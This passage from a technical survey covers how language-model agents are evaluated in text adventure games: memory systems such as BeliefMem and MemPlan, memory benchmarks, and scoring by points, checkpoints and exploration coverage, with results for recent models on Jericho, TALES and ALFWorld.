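| Gemini 3 Flash, transcript, no special training | 97.5% | 72.5% |

LAMB also uses only about 4,000 input tokens per ALFWorld task, while untrained Qwen3-8B used 297,000 with the transcript. But training LAMB requires expert play and the simulator's record of the true state. Gemini 3 Flash did better in ALFWorld without either, so a compact memory is mainly useful for improving the performance of small models.

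### A graph of rooms and objects

A knowledge graph is easier to inspect. KG-A2C, a reinforcement-learning agent from Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht (2020), in *Graph Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Natural Language Action Spaces*, builds one as it plays:

1. After each command, the agent collects the room description, the game's reply and its inventory.
2. A program called OpenIE extracts facts from the text as triples of subject, relation and object, such as ⟨chest, is, locked⟩.
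3. The agent picks out words that might name objects and keeps those that the game lets it examine. It links the objects it is carrying to a node called "you" and the others to the current room.
4. If the agent has moved, it links the two rooms, as in ⟨kitchen, down, cellar⟩.
5. A neural network turns the graph into a vector, which helps the agent choose its next command.

The graph also restricts what the agent can type. When filling in a template such as "open _", KG-A2C chooses only from objects in its graph, plus a few random words in case the game requires something the agent has not yet seen.

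*NeSyFS* (2026) explains that such structure is appealing because plain text stores facts as disconnected fragments, which makes related facts hard to retrieve together. With a graph of the house, an agent can follow links from the cellar to the bedroom without rereading how it got there. But the graph is only as reliable as the program that extracts the facts. It also needs a way to remove outdated facts, or it will still show the lamp on the bed after the agent has taken it.

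The evidence that the graph improved play is weak. KG-A2C scored 34 points in *Zork I*, while an older agent that used the same templates scored 9.9. But when Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht removed the graph, the agent still reached about 34 and learned only slightly more slowly. That version still had some memory through its recurrent networks. They also compared the full agent with one that kept the graph but could name any object, which tests the restriction on commands rather than the graph's value as memory. In their published scores, the full agent was ahead in nine games, behind in seven and level in twelve.

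### Summaries and failed searches

A language model can also write its own memory. In *ABBEL* (2025), the agent calls the model twice at each step. In the first call, the model updates a short description of its beliefs to account for the latest action and observation. In the second, it chooses an action based on that description, without access to the full history.

Such a summary is short and readable, but each rewrite can lose information. If each rewrite had a 98% chance of preserving the fact that the bedroom contains a wardrobe, that fact would have only a 13% chance of surviving 100 rewrites. Once it is lost, the agent can recover it only by going back to look.

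Summaries and graphs often record what the agent found but not where it searched without success. *MemPlan* (Song and Hoehndorf, 2026) stores both. Its agent uses a language model to translate between the game's text and logical facts, and a conventional planning program to choose actions. If the agent needs a key it has not seen, the planning program creates a placeholder for the key and lists the places it might be. The agent searches the most plausible places first. If it finds a drawer empty, the program excludes that drawer from later plans.

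Song and Hoehndorf tested the parts of this design in 21 runs on seven TextWorld games. The complete agent earned every available point in an average of 31 commands and never repeated a search. Without the record of failed searches, it earned 64% of the points, took 60 commands and repeated 12 searches per run. Without placeholders, it earned 27%, because the planner couldn't make plans involving objects the agent hadn't seen.

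The exclusions are permanent, which is risky when the reason for a failure is unclear. An agent that mistakes a rejected command for evidence that a drawer is empty will never look there again. MemPlan also requires a complete set of rules for the game and a list of admissible commands, so it can't show whether an agent would discover the rules itself.

### Belief Memory

Liao and colleagues try to avoid such premature conclusions with BeliefMem, a system that stores several possible explanations of what the agent has observed, each with a probability. It addresses a problem they call self-reinforcing error. For example, an agent that pulls the wardrobe and reads "It doesn't move" may record that the wardrobe is jammed. It then stays away from the wardrobe, so it never sees anything that would correct the record.

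BeliefMem groups competing conclusions by subject, such as the condition of the wardrobe, and updates them like this:

1. A language model reads the observation, extracts the conclusions it supports and rates the strength of the evidence for each from 0 to 1.
2. A new conclusion enters the memory with that rating as its probability, raised to 0.7 if it is lower and reduced to 0.9 if it is higher.
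3. If a conclusion is already stored with probability p, new evidence of strength Δ raises it to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), up to a maximum of 0.99. This formula is called noisy-OR.
4. If the observation supports a rival conclusion on the same subject, the probability of the stored one drops to 0.25. The program keeps the earlier value as a historical record.
5. To choose an action, the agent retrieves the entries most relevant to the current observation, with a preference for recent ones. It sees the competing conclusions together with their probabilities.

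Suppose the model rates the evidence for "jammed" at 0.8 after the first command below and 0.5 after the second. It rates the evidence for "opens some other way" at 0.5 after the first and 0.6 after the third.

| Command | Reply | "The wardrobe is jammed" | "It opens some other way" |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pull wardrobe` | It doesn't move. | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| `push wardrobe` | It doesn't move. | 0.90 | 0.25 |
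| `examine wardrobe` | It has a well-worn handle. | 0.25 | 0.70 |

After the second command, an agent that stored only the most likely conclusion would have dismissed the wardrobe. BeliefMem still shows the alternative, which gives the agent a reason to try `open wardrobe`.

These numbers are confidence scores, as Liao and colleagues describe them, and not a true belief state. The probabilities in the first row add up to 1.5, and a single contrary observation cuts a conclusion to 0.25 however much evidence supported it before. Noisy-OR also treats repeated evidence as new. If the agent pushed the wardrobe twice more after the second command and the model gave the same rating each time, "jammed" would rise to 0.95 and then 0.975, although the agent had learned nothing. The exact rule for updating beliefs would leave the probability unchanged after a reply that was certain to recur.

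In ALFWorld, BeliefMem completed 59.9% of the 274 tasks, averaged over familiar and new rooms. The next best method, ReadAgent, completed 54.0%, and an agent that saw only the current observation completed 22.4%.

BeliefMem's lead over ReadAgent is uncertain. Its best result came from a memory built from 1,500 recordings of expert play, while the other methods used 3,000. With 3,000, BeliefMem completed 58.7%. Liao and colleagues tried six memory sizes, and BeliefMem did worse than ReadAgent at three of them.

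The experiment also doesn't test the kind of memory that searching the house requires. The program built the memory before the test, from expert play in the training tasks, so it could hold useful experience about household tasks but not the fact that the agent had just found a particular drawer empty. The experiment included no comparison with an agent that had the transcript of its current run.

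Removing parts of BeliefMem gives some support to the idea behind it. Success fell to 28.7% when the memory kept only the most likely conclusion on each subject, and to 51.8% when it kept the alternatives but hid their probabilities, so most of the benefit came from keeping the alternatives. But ReadAgent keeps no probabilities and still reached 54.0%, so storing single conclusions need not reduce success as far as 28.7%.

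Liao and colleagues also planted 102 false conclusions in the memory and then supplied a mixture of correct and misleading observations. BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many of the false conclusions as a memory that stored one conclusion at a time. This is the most direct evidence that BeliefMem reduces self-reinforcing error, although the observations were constructed for the test rather than gathered by an agent as it explored.

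BeliefMem did poorly in a later test by Ding and colleagues, completing 6.0% of 200 ALFWorld tasks with a limit of 30 commands. This result is not directly comparable with that of Liao and colleagues, who set a limit of 50 commands and probably used a much larger model. But untrained Qwen3-8B, using only its transcript, completed 24.0% under the same 30-command limit. BeliefMem relies on a language model to extract conclusions and rate evidence, and a weak model may do this too poorly for the method to help.

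### Questions about the agent's own game

A game score depends on memory and every other skill the game requires. *EMemBench* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures memory separately by questioning agents about games they have just played. An agent plays one of 15 Jericho games for up to 200 steps. A program then generates about 80 questions from the record of that run and computes the answers from the game's data.

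The table shows GPT-5.1's accuracy when it answered from the transcript and when it used A-MEM, which stores memories as linked notes. The last column shows the accuracy of people who could consult a record of their own game and had 60 seconds per question. The examples are adapted to the house.

| Question type | Example | Transcript | A-MEM | People with a record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact | What did you do at step 4? | 76.7% | 51.4% | 80.6% |
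| Several steps | What did you do two steps before entering the cellar? | 35.7% | 34.6% | 59.4% |
| Pattern | Which room did you enter most often? | 30.7% | 21.0% | 53.9% |
| Spatial | How do you get from the cellar to the bedroom? | 34.5% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Order of events | Did you take the lamp before opening the drawer? | 54.1% | 62.7% | 76.0% |
| Logical | After which step did you first have the lamp? | 57.6% | 63.2% | 47.4% |
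| False premise | When did you find the sword? | 46.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| All questions | | 49.7% | 49.9% | 65.6% |

A-MEM gave GPT-5.1 no overall advantage. It helped with routes and false premises but made single facts harder to retrieve. It helped weaker models more, raising Qwen2.5-32B from 40.8% to 51.4% and Qwen3-32B from 44.9% to 51.9%.

High accuracy on questions with false premises can be misleading. With Mem0, another memory system, GPT-5.1 answered 92.1% of these questions correctly, but only 8.7% of questions that required several steps. It may often have answered "not answerable" because it couldn't find the relevant record.

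How the methods compare also depends on whose games the questions are about. The transcript did relatively better when every method answered questions about the same recorded games, played by GPT-4.1, while A-MEM and LangMem, a third memory system, did relatively better on the agent's own games. The share of locations an agent had visited did not reliably predict its accuracy, so an evaluator can't use that share to measure memory.

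An agent can score low on EMemBench and still remember enough to play well. A perfect belief state contains only what matters for future choices, and the command at step 4 usually doesn't matter. An agent with such a belief state would fail many of EMemBench's questions but still know exactly where to look for the key. People answering from memory got only 23.2% right. The questions about routes and about what the agent is carrying are the most relevant for judging play.

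### When the map is always in view

Another way to separate memory from decision-making is to have the program record what the agent has seen. Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte (2026), in *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability*, tested nine language models in a 19-by-21 grid drawn with text characters. The model sees the 5-by-5 area around it, and the program adds each newly seen square to a map. At every step the model receives the current map, the previous one and its exact position, then moves up, down, left or right. It can't write code or use tools.

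The model has 400 steps to reveal the whole grid in the exploration task, and the same number to reach a goal whose position is marked from the start in the navigation task. The three layouts are an easy one with a single barrier, a medium one with a winding channel and tempting recesses, and a hard one with a branching maze. The results below are for prompts that included five examples of moves.

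| Model | Grid revealed: easy | Medium | Hard | Goal reached: easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 100% | 83% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 99.9% | 45% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| QwQ-32B | 66% | 68% | 42% | 8% | 31% | 15% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61% | 44% | 38% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 58% | 24% | 30% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
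| Llama 3.3 70B | 41% | 19% | 21% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38% | 46% | 52% | 31% | 8% | 54% |
| Mistral Large | 37% | 40% | 41% | 23% | 0% | 15% |
| Random moves | 54% | 46% | 36% | 8% | 3% | 8% |

Without the examples, GPT-5 revealed 89% of the hard layout, but six of the nine models revealed less of the easy and medium layouts than random moves did. Many models favoured moving up and right. They got stuck in corners and repeated the same moves for tens of steps, sometimes more than 100.

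The map showed these models where the unexplored squares were, so forgetting them wasn't the problem. The models lacked a full record of their moves, so they might not have known that they were going in circles, but good exploration here doesn't require that record. A simple rule is to take one step at a time along the shortest known route to the nearest square from which the agent will see something new. Every step then either reveals something or brings the agent closer to doing so, which rules out endless loops.

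Some of the errors may come from misreading the map. Most of the openly available models kept running into walls, and a grid of characters is an awkward format for a language model. GPT-5 mini is the clearest example of a model that could read the map and navigate but chose its actions badly. It revealed the entire medium layout when told to explore, yet it never reached the goal in the same layout, probably because it kept heading towards the goal when it needed to take a detour.

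Longer routes are weaker evidence of bad choices, because only a player who already knew the map could be sure of finding the shortest one. In the medium layout, GPT-5 took 44 steps to reach the goal, and the shortest route is 25 steps.

Evaluators can use the same method in a text game by running the agent once with its usual memory and once with an accurate list of what it has already seen, updated after every command. In the house, the list after ten commands would include "drawer: empty", "cupboard: empty" and "wardrobe: not opened". An agent that succeeds only with the list probably has a memory problem. If an agent has the list and still goes back to the drawer, better memory alone won't help.

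## Scoring progress through a game

An agent that explores and remembers well should get further in a game. Evaluators usually measure progress in one of three ways: they divide the agent's in-game points by the maximum to get a normalised score, record whether the agent finished the game, or label checkpoints in advance and count how many the agent reaches.

### Points, completion and checkpoints

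*Zork I* has a maximum score of 350 points, so an agent that earns 75 has a normalised score of 75/350, or 21%. The share of necessary puzzles it has solved may be different, because the game's designers decided what each achievement was worth, and some necessary steps, such as taking the lamp, are worth nothing. If an evaluator listed 20 necessary events, an agent with 75 points might have reached three of them (15%) or six (30%).

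The measures differ even more in the house with the locked chest. Suppose the evaluator chooses four checkpoints: taking the lamp, taking the key, opening the chest and taking the coin.

| What the agent has done | Points | Finished | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walked back and forth between hall and kitchen | 0% | no | 0% |
| Found the drawer and cupboard empty | 0% | no | 0% |
| Taken the lamp and the key | 0% | no | 50% |
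| Also opened the chest | 0% | no | 75% |
| Also taken the coin | 100% | yes | 100% |

TextQuests uses checkpoints. For each game g, Phan and colleagues define progress P_g as the highest percentage of checkpoints the agent has completed at any point in the run, so restoring an earlier position doesn't lower it. The overall score is the plain average over the N games:

Average game progress = (1/N) · Σ P_g

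Phan and colleagues distrust the built-in points because Infocom often designed them to reward exploration and cleverness or to encourage replaying, rather than to track progress through the main story. *The Witness*, a detective story, has as many as 30 endings. In both *The Witness* and *Moonmist*, a player can finish the game without earning all the points, so a successful playthrough can have a normalised score below 100%.

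Checkpoints also have a weakness, because the score depends on which ones the evaluator chooses. If the evaluator added "open the wardrobe" as a fifth checkpoint in the house game, the score of an agent with the lamp and key would rise from 50% to 60% without the agent doing anything more. A checkpoint is also unfair if the player can finish the game without passing it.

Counting completed games requires the fewest judgements, but it helps little when a game is too hard for every agent. Without hints, no model finished a TextQuests game, although average progress ranged from 4.8% to 37.8%. With hints, the two measures sometimes ranked models differently. Qwen 3 Thinking finished one game and averaged 29.8% progress, while GPT-4.1 finished none and averaged 37.5%.

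Completion is a suitable measure for a small game with a clear ending. *claude opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a dungeon of ten rooms in which the player needs three keys to unlock the exit. An agent using Claude Opus 5 was the first to get out. Scoring by completion alone gives every earlier attempt the same failing score, whether the agent had found two keys or none.

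### When exploration earns nothing

Checkpoints on the way to the ending give no credit for optional exploration. In the house, an agent that has ruled out the drawer and cupboard scores 0%, the same as one that only walked back and forth.

The built-in points that Phan and colleagues distrust can therefore be more useful for testing exploration. But they cover only the discoveries a designer thought worth rewarding, so they can't replace a direct measure of coverage.

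Exploration also uses up commands. Entropic Thoughts' *Evaluating LLMs Playing Text Adventures* counts the achievements an agent earns within a turn limit. It considered exempting examine commands from that limit, because more powerful models examine more and it seemed odd to penalise them for being methodical. It decided against this because examining things is probably part of how those models get further. Counting these commands is better for a test of exploration, since an agent that can examine everything without using turns never has to decide what is worth examining.

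Another option is to leave the exploratory attempts unscored. Epoch AI does this in a test based on the card game *Earthborne Rangers*. A run normally consists of ten playthroughs, and the main score is the better of the last two. Epoch tells the agents this in advance, so they can use the first eight to experiment and take notes. An evaluator could do the same with a text game, but the score would measure how well an agent uses what it learned in earlier attempts rather than how well it copes with an unfamiliar world.

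### Comparing an agent with a walkthrough

A normalised score is hard to interpret without knowing how many points the agent had time to earn. In *Zork I*, 75 points is 74% of the walkthrough's score after 100 commands, but only 21% of its score after 400.

A model's raw score can rise with more commands while falling as a share of the walkthrough's score after the same number of commands. OpenAI's o3 scored more in *Zork I* with 1,000 commands than with 100, but its share fell from 46% to 21%.

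The walkthrough's score is still only a lower bound on the achievable score, since its order may not be the fastest for collecting points. In *Monsters of Murdac*, for example, the walkthrough has 18% of the points after 100 commands and still 18% after 200. A player who knew the game and wanted points might do some of the later tasks first. Some walkthroughs also miss points. The one for *Lost Pig* ends with six of the seven available points (85.7%), while GPT-6 Astra got all seven in every run.

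This is one reason Cui and colleagues don't divide agents' scores by the walkthrough's. The other is that undivided scores can be compared across budgets, so a reader can see how many points an agent gained between command 100 and command 500. They list the walkthrough's score separately, which lets readers make either comparison.

A player who has never seen the game also can't be expected to match the walkthrough. With a limit of eleven commands in the house, even an agent with perfect memory and inference could finish only if it guessed right at every turn. A player who knows everything about the game could score at least as much as the walkthrough, but that score is usually well above what a first-time player could reach. Nobody has calculated what a perfect first-time player would score in human-written games.

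### Results in late 2026

The strongest models score close to the maximum in the generated worlds. The seven highest-ranked models in the current version of TALES all score 100% in TextWorld and ALFWorld, between 89% and 100% in TextWorldExpress, and between 91% and 96% in ScienceWorld.

Jericho's human-written games still leave a lot of room for improvement. The table gives average normalised scores over its 54 games.

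| Player | 100 commands | 500 commands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 24.9% | 66.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 (one run per game) | 22.8% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.2% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.0% | 57.0% |
| Walkthrough | 58.2% | 95.8% |

Cui and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 five times on each game, at maximum reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra submitted its commands through a tool, while Claude Opus 5.5 wrote them as plain text. This probably doesn't explain the 10-point gap between their scores, since using the tool changed Claude Opus 4.6's score by only 1.6 points.

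GPT-6 Astra trails the walkthrough by 33 points after 100 commands and by 29 after 500, so the gap barely narrows. Over the same span, its score rises from 43% to 70% of the walkthrough's. The percentage makes GPT-6 Astra's progress look greater partly because the walkthrough has few points left to gain by command 500, having already earned them all in most of the games.

### Where the missing points are

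In 29 of the 54 games, none of GPT-6 Astra's five runs reached the maximum score. In eight of those 29, even the walkthrough falls short of the maximum after 500 commands, and these eight games account for 20% of the gap between GPT-6 Astra and the walkthrough. In the other 21, the walkthrough reaches the maximum within 500 commands. Those 21 games account for 76% of the gap, so a lack of time is not the main reason for it.

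Individual games show how uneven the results are. These are scores after 500 commands.

| Game | Walkthrough | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Zork I* | 100% | 85.7% | 100% |
| *Zork III* | 100% | 100% | 91.4% |
| *Hunter, in Darkness* | 100% | 100% | 20.0% |
| *Infidel* | 100% | 59.8% | 6.0% |
| *Trinity* | 78.0% | 26.6% | 30.4% |
| *Anchorhead* | 64.0% | 22.0% | 17.8% |
| *Spellbreaker* | 100% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
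| *Sorcerer* | 100% | 10.0% | 11.0% |

In *Sorcerer* and *Spellbreaker*, both models earned less in 500 commands than the walkthrough does in its first 50 (23.7% and 13.3%). More commands would be unlikely to help much unless the models played differently. The models' scores are nearly identical in each game, which suggests that both got stuck at the same early obstacles, although only the transcripts could confirm this.

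High scores are also hard to explain from the table alone. *Zork I* is one of the best-documented text games, so part of a high score on it may come from a memorized walkthrough.

### Averaging over unequal games

The Jericho average gives every game the same weight, whatever its length or number of points. *Lost Pig* has seven points and *Zork I* has 350, so one point in *Lost Pig* counts as much as 50 in *Zork I*.

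Some points require no play. In *Colossal Cave Adventure*, the weakest models all score exactly 10.3%, apparently because the game starts the player with 36 of its 350 points. Several of these models average 0.3% on Jericho, and more than half of that average comes from this one game.

The games also differ greatly in length. In 20 of them, following the walkthrough earns every point within 100 commands. Averaging the published 500-command scores separately for these short games is more informative than averaging them over all the games.

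| Games | Walkthrough | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 short games | 100% | 98.0% | 81.4% |
| 34 longer games | 93.3% | 48.7% | 42.6% |
| All 54 | 95.8% | 66.9% | 57.0% |

GPT-6 Astra earns nearly all the available points in the short games but only about half in the longer ones. It leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 17 points in the short games and by 6 in the longer ones. For an evaluator interested in long exploration, the overall scores therefore overstate the gap between the two models.

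Five games, four of them short, account for 57% of GPT-6 Astra's overall lead over Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra would probably still lead without them. It scores higher in 33 games, Claude Opus 5.5 scores higher in ten, and they tie in eleven.

Averages can also hide reversals. In *Inhumane*, Claude Opus 5 averaged 53.3% with 100 commands, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 20.0% and 22.2% with 500 commands.

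The total TALES score combines tasks that differ even more. It weights all 122 tasks equally. Since 68 of them are in generated worlds, a model that solved all of those and earned nothing in Jericho would score 55.7%. The top-ranked model, Claude Fable 5, scores 64.2%, and only about 10 of those points come from Jericho. The nine versions of Simon Says, which involve no exploration, make up 7% of the total.

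GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both have a total score of 57.5%, but GPT-5 scores 17.2% on Jericho and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 13.0%. GPT-5 loses this lead mainly on TextWorldExpress, where most tasks are Simon Says. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the total depends on the mix of tasks, and they publish separate scores for each source, which are much more useful than the total for judging exploration.

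### How many runs

Cui and colleagues run each model five times on each game and suggest that three runs may be enough when money is short. Three runs are reasonable for an average over many games, because lucky and unlucky runs partly cancel out. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation between runs was 4.8 points in an average Jericho game but only 1.8 points for the overall Jericho score.

Three runs are much less reliable for a single game, especially one with a large reward that the agent sometimes misses. If an agent finishes such a game half the time, three runs will all have the same result one time in four. With five runs, this happens one time in 16.

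*The Moonlit Tower* appears to be a game of this kind, since every five-run average in the 100-command results is a multiple of 20%. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 80% and GPT-5.4 averaged 20%, which would mean that Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in four of its five runs and GPT-5.4 in one. The game accounts for about half of Claude Opus 4.7's 2.1-point lead over GPT-5.4 on Jericho.

Phan and colleagues ran each model once with hints and once without. Small differences in their results, such as the 0.8-point gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 mini without hints, may therefore be due to chance.

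Extra runs don't always add information. Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing without extended reasoning, had a standard deviation of zero across its five runs of the Jericho games. Repeated runs of one game also can't show how the model would do in others, so an evaluator who can generate new games will often learn more by testing the agent on five different games than on the same game five times.

### The same score with and without exploration

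Two agents can play very differently and both score 100% in the house. One opens the wardrobe first, by luck or because it already knows where the key is, and finishes in eleven commands. The other searches the drawer and the cupboard first and finishes several commands later. Only the second has shown that it can recover from a wrong guess, but it would get the lower score if the evaluator gave a bonus for speed.

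A low score can leave out just as much. In one *Zork I* run that Cui and colleagues describe, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 40 points by command 71, then spent the last 30 commands revisiting places and retrying failed actions. An agent that spent those commands mapping new rooms without earning a point would have had the same final score.

Recording when an agent scores each point gives the evaluator slightly more information. Cui and colleagues compared five strong models that reason before acting with five that don't. The reasoning models gained points in the last 25 of their 100 commands in 33.6% of Jericho runs, compared with 19.5% for the others. A late gain shows that the agent was still making progress, but if the score stays the same, the agent could be either in the middle of a long search or stuck in a loop.

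## Measuring what the agent discovered

An agent that scores zero in the house may never have opened the wardrobe containing the key. It may also have found the key and lost track of it, or it may know where the key is and still wander around the kitchen. These failures have different remedies, but the score doesn't distinguish them. An evaluator therefore has to measure separately what the agent observed, what it knows afterwards and what it does with that knowledge.

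### Counting what the agent came across

*Look Before You Leap* measures exposure with Exploration Checkpoint Coverage. Before the run, the evaluator lists the facts that a competent explorer should be able to discover. Coverage is the fraction of these facts that the agent finds. Unlike the checkpoints in TextQuests, these facts don't have to be on the path to the game's ending.

Suppose the evaluator lists ten checkpoints for the house. The agent opens the drawer, goes north, opens the cupboard, returns to the hall, goes east, takes the lamp and stops.

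| Kind of checkpoint | Found | Not found |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms | hall, kitchen, bedroom | cellar |
| Objects | lamp | key, coin |
| Actions that work | opening the drawer, opening the cupboard | opening the wardrobe |

The agent has found six of the ten, so its coverage is 0.6. An agent that only walked between the hall and the kitchen would have a coverage of 0.2. Both have zero points.

A program can build the list of facts from the game's internal state by collecting every reachable room, object and action, then removing duplicates and irrelevant entries. It checks the run by matching text, so no language model has to judge it. A room counts once the game prints its description, an object once it appears in the reply to an interaction, and an action once it succeeds. Unlike a count bonus, a fixed list gives no credit when the agent merely changes a room's description.

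As with progress checkpoints, the result depends on what the evaluator lists. Each checkpoint has equal weight, so finding the hall, where the agent starts, counts as much as finding the key. An action counts only if it succeeds, so an agent that tries the chest and learns it is locked gets no credit unless the evaluator adds the lock as a checkpoint.

*Clearing the Fog* (2026) also distinguishes things an agent has only been shown from things it has inspected. On a shopping site, the agent is shown a product in the search results and inspects it by opening its page. In the house, a player sees the wardrobe when they enter the bedroom but inspects it only by opening it.

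Coverage also ignores what an agent could work out. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Space*, measure how far the observations narrow down the possibilities. If each of N objects could start in any of M positions, and Cᵢ positions remain possible for object i, then

information gain = 1 − (Σ log₂ Cᵢ) ÷ (N log₂ M)

For the key alone, M is 3. If the agent finds the drawer empty, two possible positions remain and the gain is 1 − log₂ 2 ÷ log₂ 3, or 0.37. If it finds the cupboard empty too, only the wardrobe remains and the gain is 1. Under coverage, the key would still count as undiscovered. Information gain is closer to the belief state than coverage is, but computing it requires a program that can enumerate the possibilities, which is impractical for most human-written games.

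### Exploring without a task

An agent may be able to complete an ordinary game's task without seeing the rest of the world, so *Look Before You Leap* removes the task. The researchers placed each model in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and TextCraft. In TextCraft, the player gathers materials and combines them using recipes it has to discover. The researchers gave the model up to 100 commands and prompted it to explore systematically and to trust its observations over its expectations.

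Each model then wrote a summary of what it had learned. To test whether the summaries were useful, the researchers gave them to Qwen3-4B, a small open model, which attempted tasks in the same environments. The last column shows how Qwen3-4B's success rate changed compared with having no summary.

| Explorer | Average coverage | Change in Qwen3-4B's success, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |
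| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on task reward | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on task reward | 12.6% | −1.2 |

Using more commands did not guarantee more coverage. In ScienceWorld, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Opus 4.5 both used nearly all of their 100 commands, but Llama 3.1 8B covered 33.7% of the checkpoints and Claude Opus 4.5 89.3%. Claude Opus 4.5's summaries also helped most in ScienceWorld, raising Qwen3-4B's success from 5.2% to 16.9%.

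Training on task reward alone made both Qwen models worse explorers. Qwen2.5-7B mostly stopped too soon, and its average exploration of ScienceWorld fell from 63 commands to 7. Qwen3-4B used more commands in ALFWorld after training (36 instead of 19) but covered slightly less. In one bedroom, a task-trained agent typed `done` as its first command. Its summary contained only statements that are true of almost any household game and a remark that it needed to explore.

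### Rewarding coverage

The researchers then used coverage as a reward. Their training method, group relative policy optimisation, has the agent play the same situation eight times and compares each run with the average of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

In exploration runs the reward is coverage, and in task runs it is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training makes the choices in runs with a positive advantage more likely. If coverage in a group averages 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a run that reaches 0.6 is two standard deviations above the average, so its advantage is +2. The main version of the training uses five task runs for every exploration run.

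The trained agents took the tests in two ways. In direct execution, the agent starts on its task at once. The alternative, Explore-then-Act, has three steps:

1. The agent explores for a fixed number of commands without knowing the task.
2. It writes a summary of the layout, the objects, the commands that work and the constraints it has found.
3. It receives the task, with the summary in its prompt.

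The table shows Qwen3-4B's success rate averaged over the three environments.

| Training | Direct execution | Explore-then-Act |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Task reward only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Coverage reward only | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Both | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Adding the coverage reward to task training raised direct success by 3.3 points, and exploring first added another 2.3. Agents trained only on the task gained nothing on average from the same extra commands, so the commands alone don't explain the improvement. Qwen2.5-7B followed the same pattern, with a success rate of 68.4% after task training, 70.9% after combined training and 73.1% when it also explored first.

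The combined training had a larger effect on how agents failed. In failed runs, the share of repeated actions fell from 63.4% to 24.9%. The rate of recovery from errors rose from zero to 20.1%.

It is less clear that the agents learned a general habit of exploring. Coverage reward doubled Qwen3-4B's success, even though the agent received no reward for finishing tasks. But because an action counts only when it succeeds, this reward also teaches the agent how to phrase commands in these games. The researchers did not test the trained agents in an unfamiliar kind of game.

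The ALFWorld results are probably also slightly inflated, because the researchers chose their training mixture using the same test results that appear in their main comparison. They tested eight mixtures on ALFWorld, from exploration only to tasks only, and chose five to one because it did best.

### Why a little exploration can hurt

Summaries from the weak explorers lowered Qwen3-4B's success in all three environments. *Look Before You Leap* attributes this to shallow or repetitive exploration, which fills the prompt with incomplete information. The losses are small, at most 3.4 points, and they share a baseline, Qwen3-4B's runs without a summary. If Qwen3-4B was a little lucky in those runs, every summary would look slightly worse than it is.

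A second experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers varied how many commands the agent could use to explore ALFWorld and again passed the summaries to Qwen3-4B. When exploration was limited to only 10 commands, the summaries lowered Qwen3-4B's success, even when they came from an agent trained on coverage.

The harm from summaries does not closely follow coverage. Qwen3-4B covered more before its task training than after, yet its earlier summaries lowered scores by 2.2 points and its later ones by 0.8. This may be because a nearly empty summary is easy to ignore. In the house, a note that containers may hold useful things would do no damage, but a note that there is no key, written after opening only the drawer, could end the next player's search.

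### Moved objects and changed rules

An agent can also do well in ALFWorld by relying on habits from training, such as looking for mugs on kitchen counters. To test for this, *Look Before You Leap* describes three altered versions of its 274 ALFWorld test tasks:

- The researchers moved target objects, for example from the kitchen counter to a bedroom drawer.
- They changed what some actions require, so that a container that normally starts open might be closed, or the player might have to clear a surface before using it.
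- They added similar objects, such as several extra books when the task asks for a particular one.

The agent trained only on tasks lost much of its success. The agent that had combined training and explored first had the highest success rate and the smallest drop.

This is better evidence of adaptation than the ordinary ALFWorld results, particularly the version with changed requirements, where an agent has to notice that a familiar action no longer works. But the commands and household setting stayed the same, and the worlds were small enough to explore in advance. The researchers acknowledge that many real environments are too large for that, so an agent would have to decide what to investigate based on its task.

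### Asking the agent what it found

Coverage shows that certain text reached the agent, but the agent may have ignored or forgotten it. An evaluator can check by asking questions.

*Interactive Language Learning by Question Answering* (Yuan, Côté and colleagues, 2019) introduces QAit, a test in which the agent enters a house generated by TextWorld with a question to answer and no other goal. The agent has up to 80 commands to find out where an object is, whether it exists, or whether it has some property. Questions about properties use made-up names, so background knowledge doesn't help. To answer "Is ghargh edible?", the agent has to find the ghargh, pick it up and try to eat it.

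Osborne and colleagues point out that questions about location and existence can require an agent to visit every state in the worst case. One sighting is enough to show that an object exists, but the agent has to search everywhere to be sure that it doesn't.

Yuan and colleagues also measured whether the agent had enough evidence when it stopped. When the agent had to find an object's location, the object had to appear in its last observation. When it had to determine whether an object existed and the object did not, the evidence score was the share of rooms and containers it had searched. When it had to identify a property, it had to run a suitable test, such as trying to cut food with an object to find out whether the object was sharp.

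The agents were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. Among those trained on a practically unlimited supply of generated houses, the best correctly answered 28.0% of location questions in new houses with a familiar map, while people correctly answered all of them. These networks always answered correctly when the object was in view, so their difficulty was finding it. The result doesn't measure memory, because the networks could read the answer from the text in front of them.

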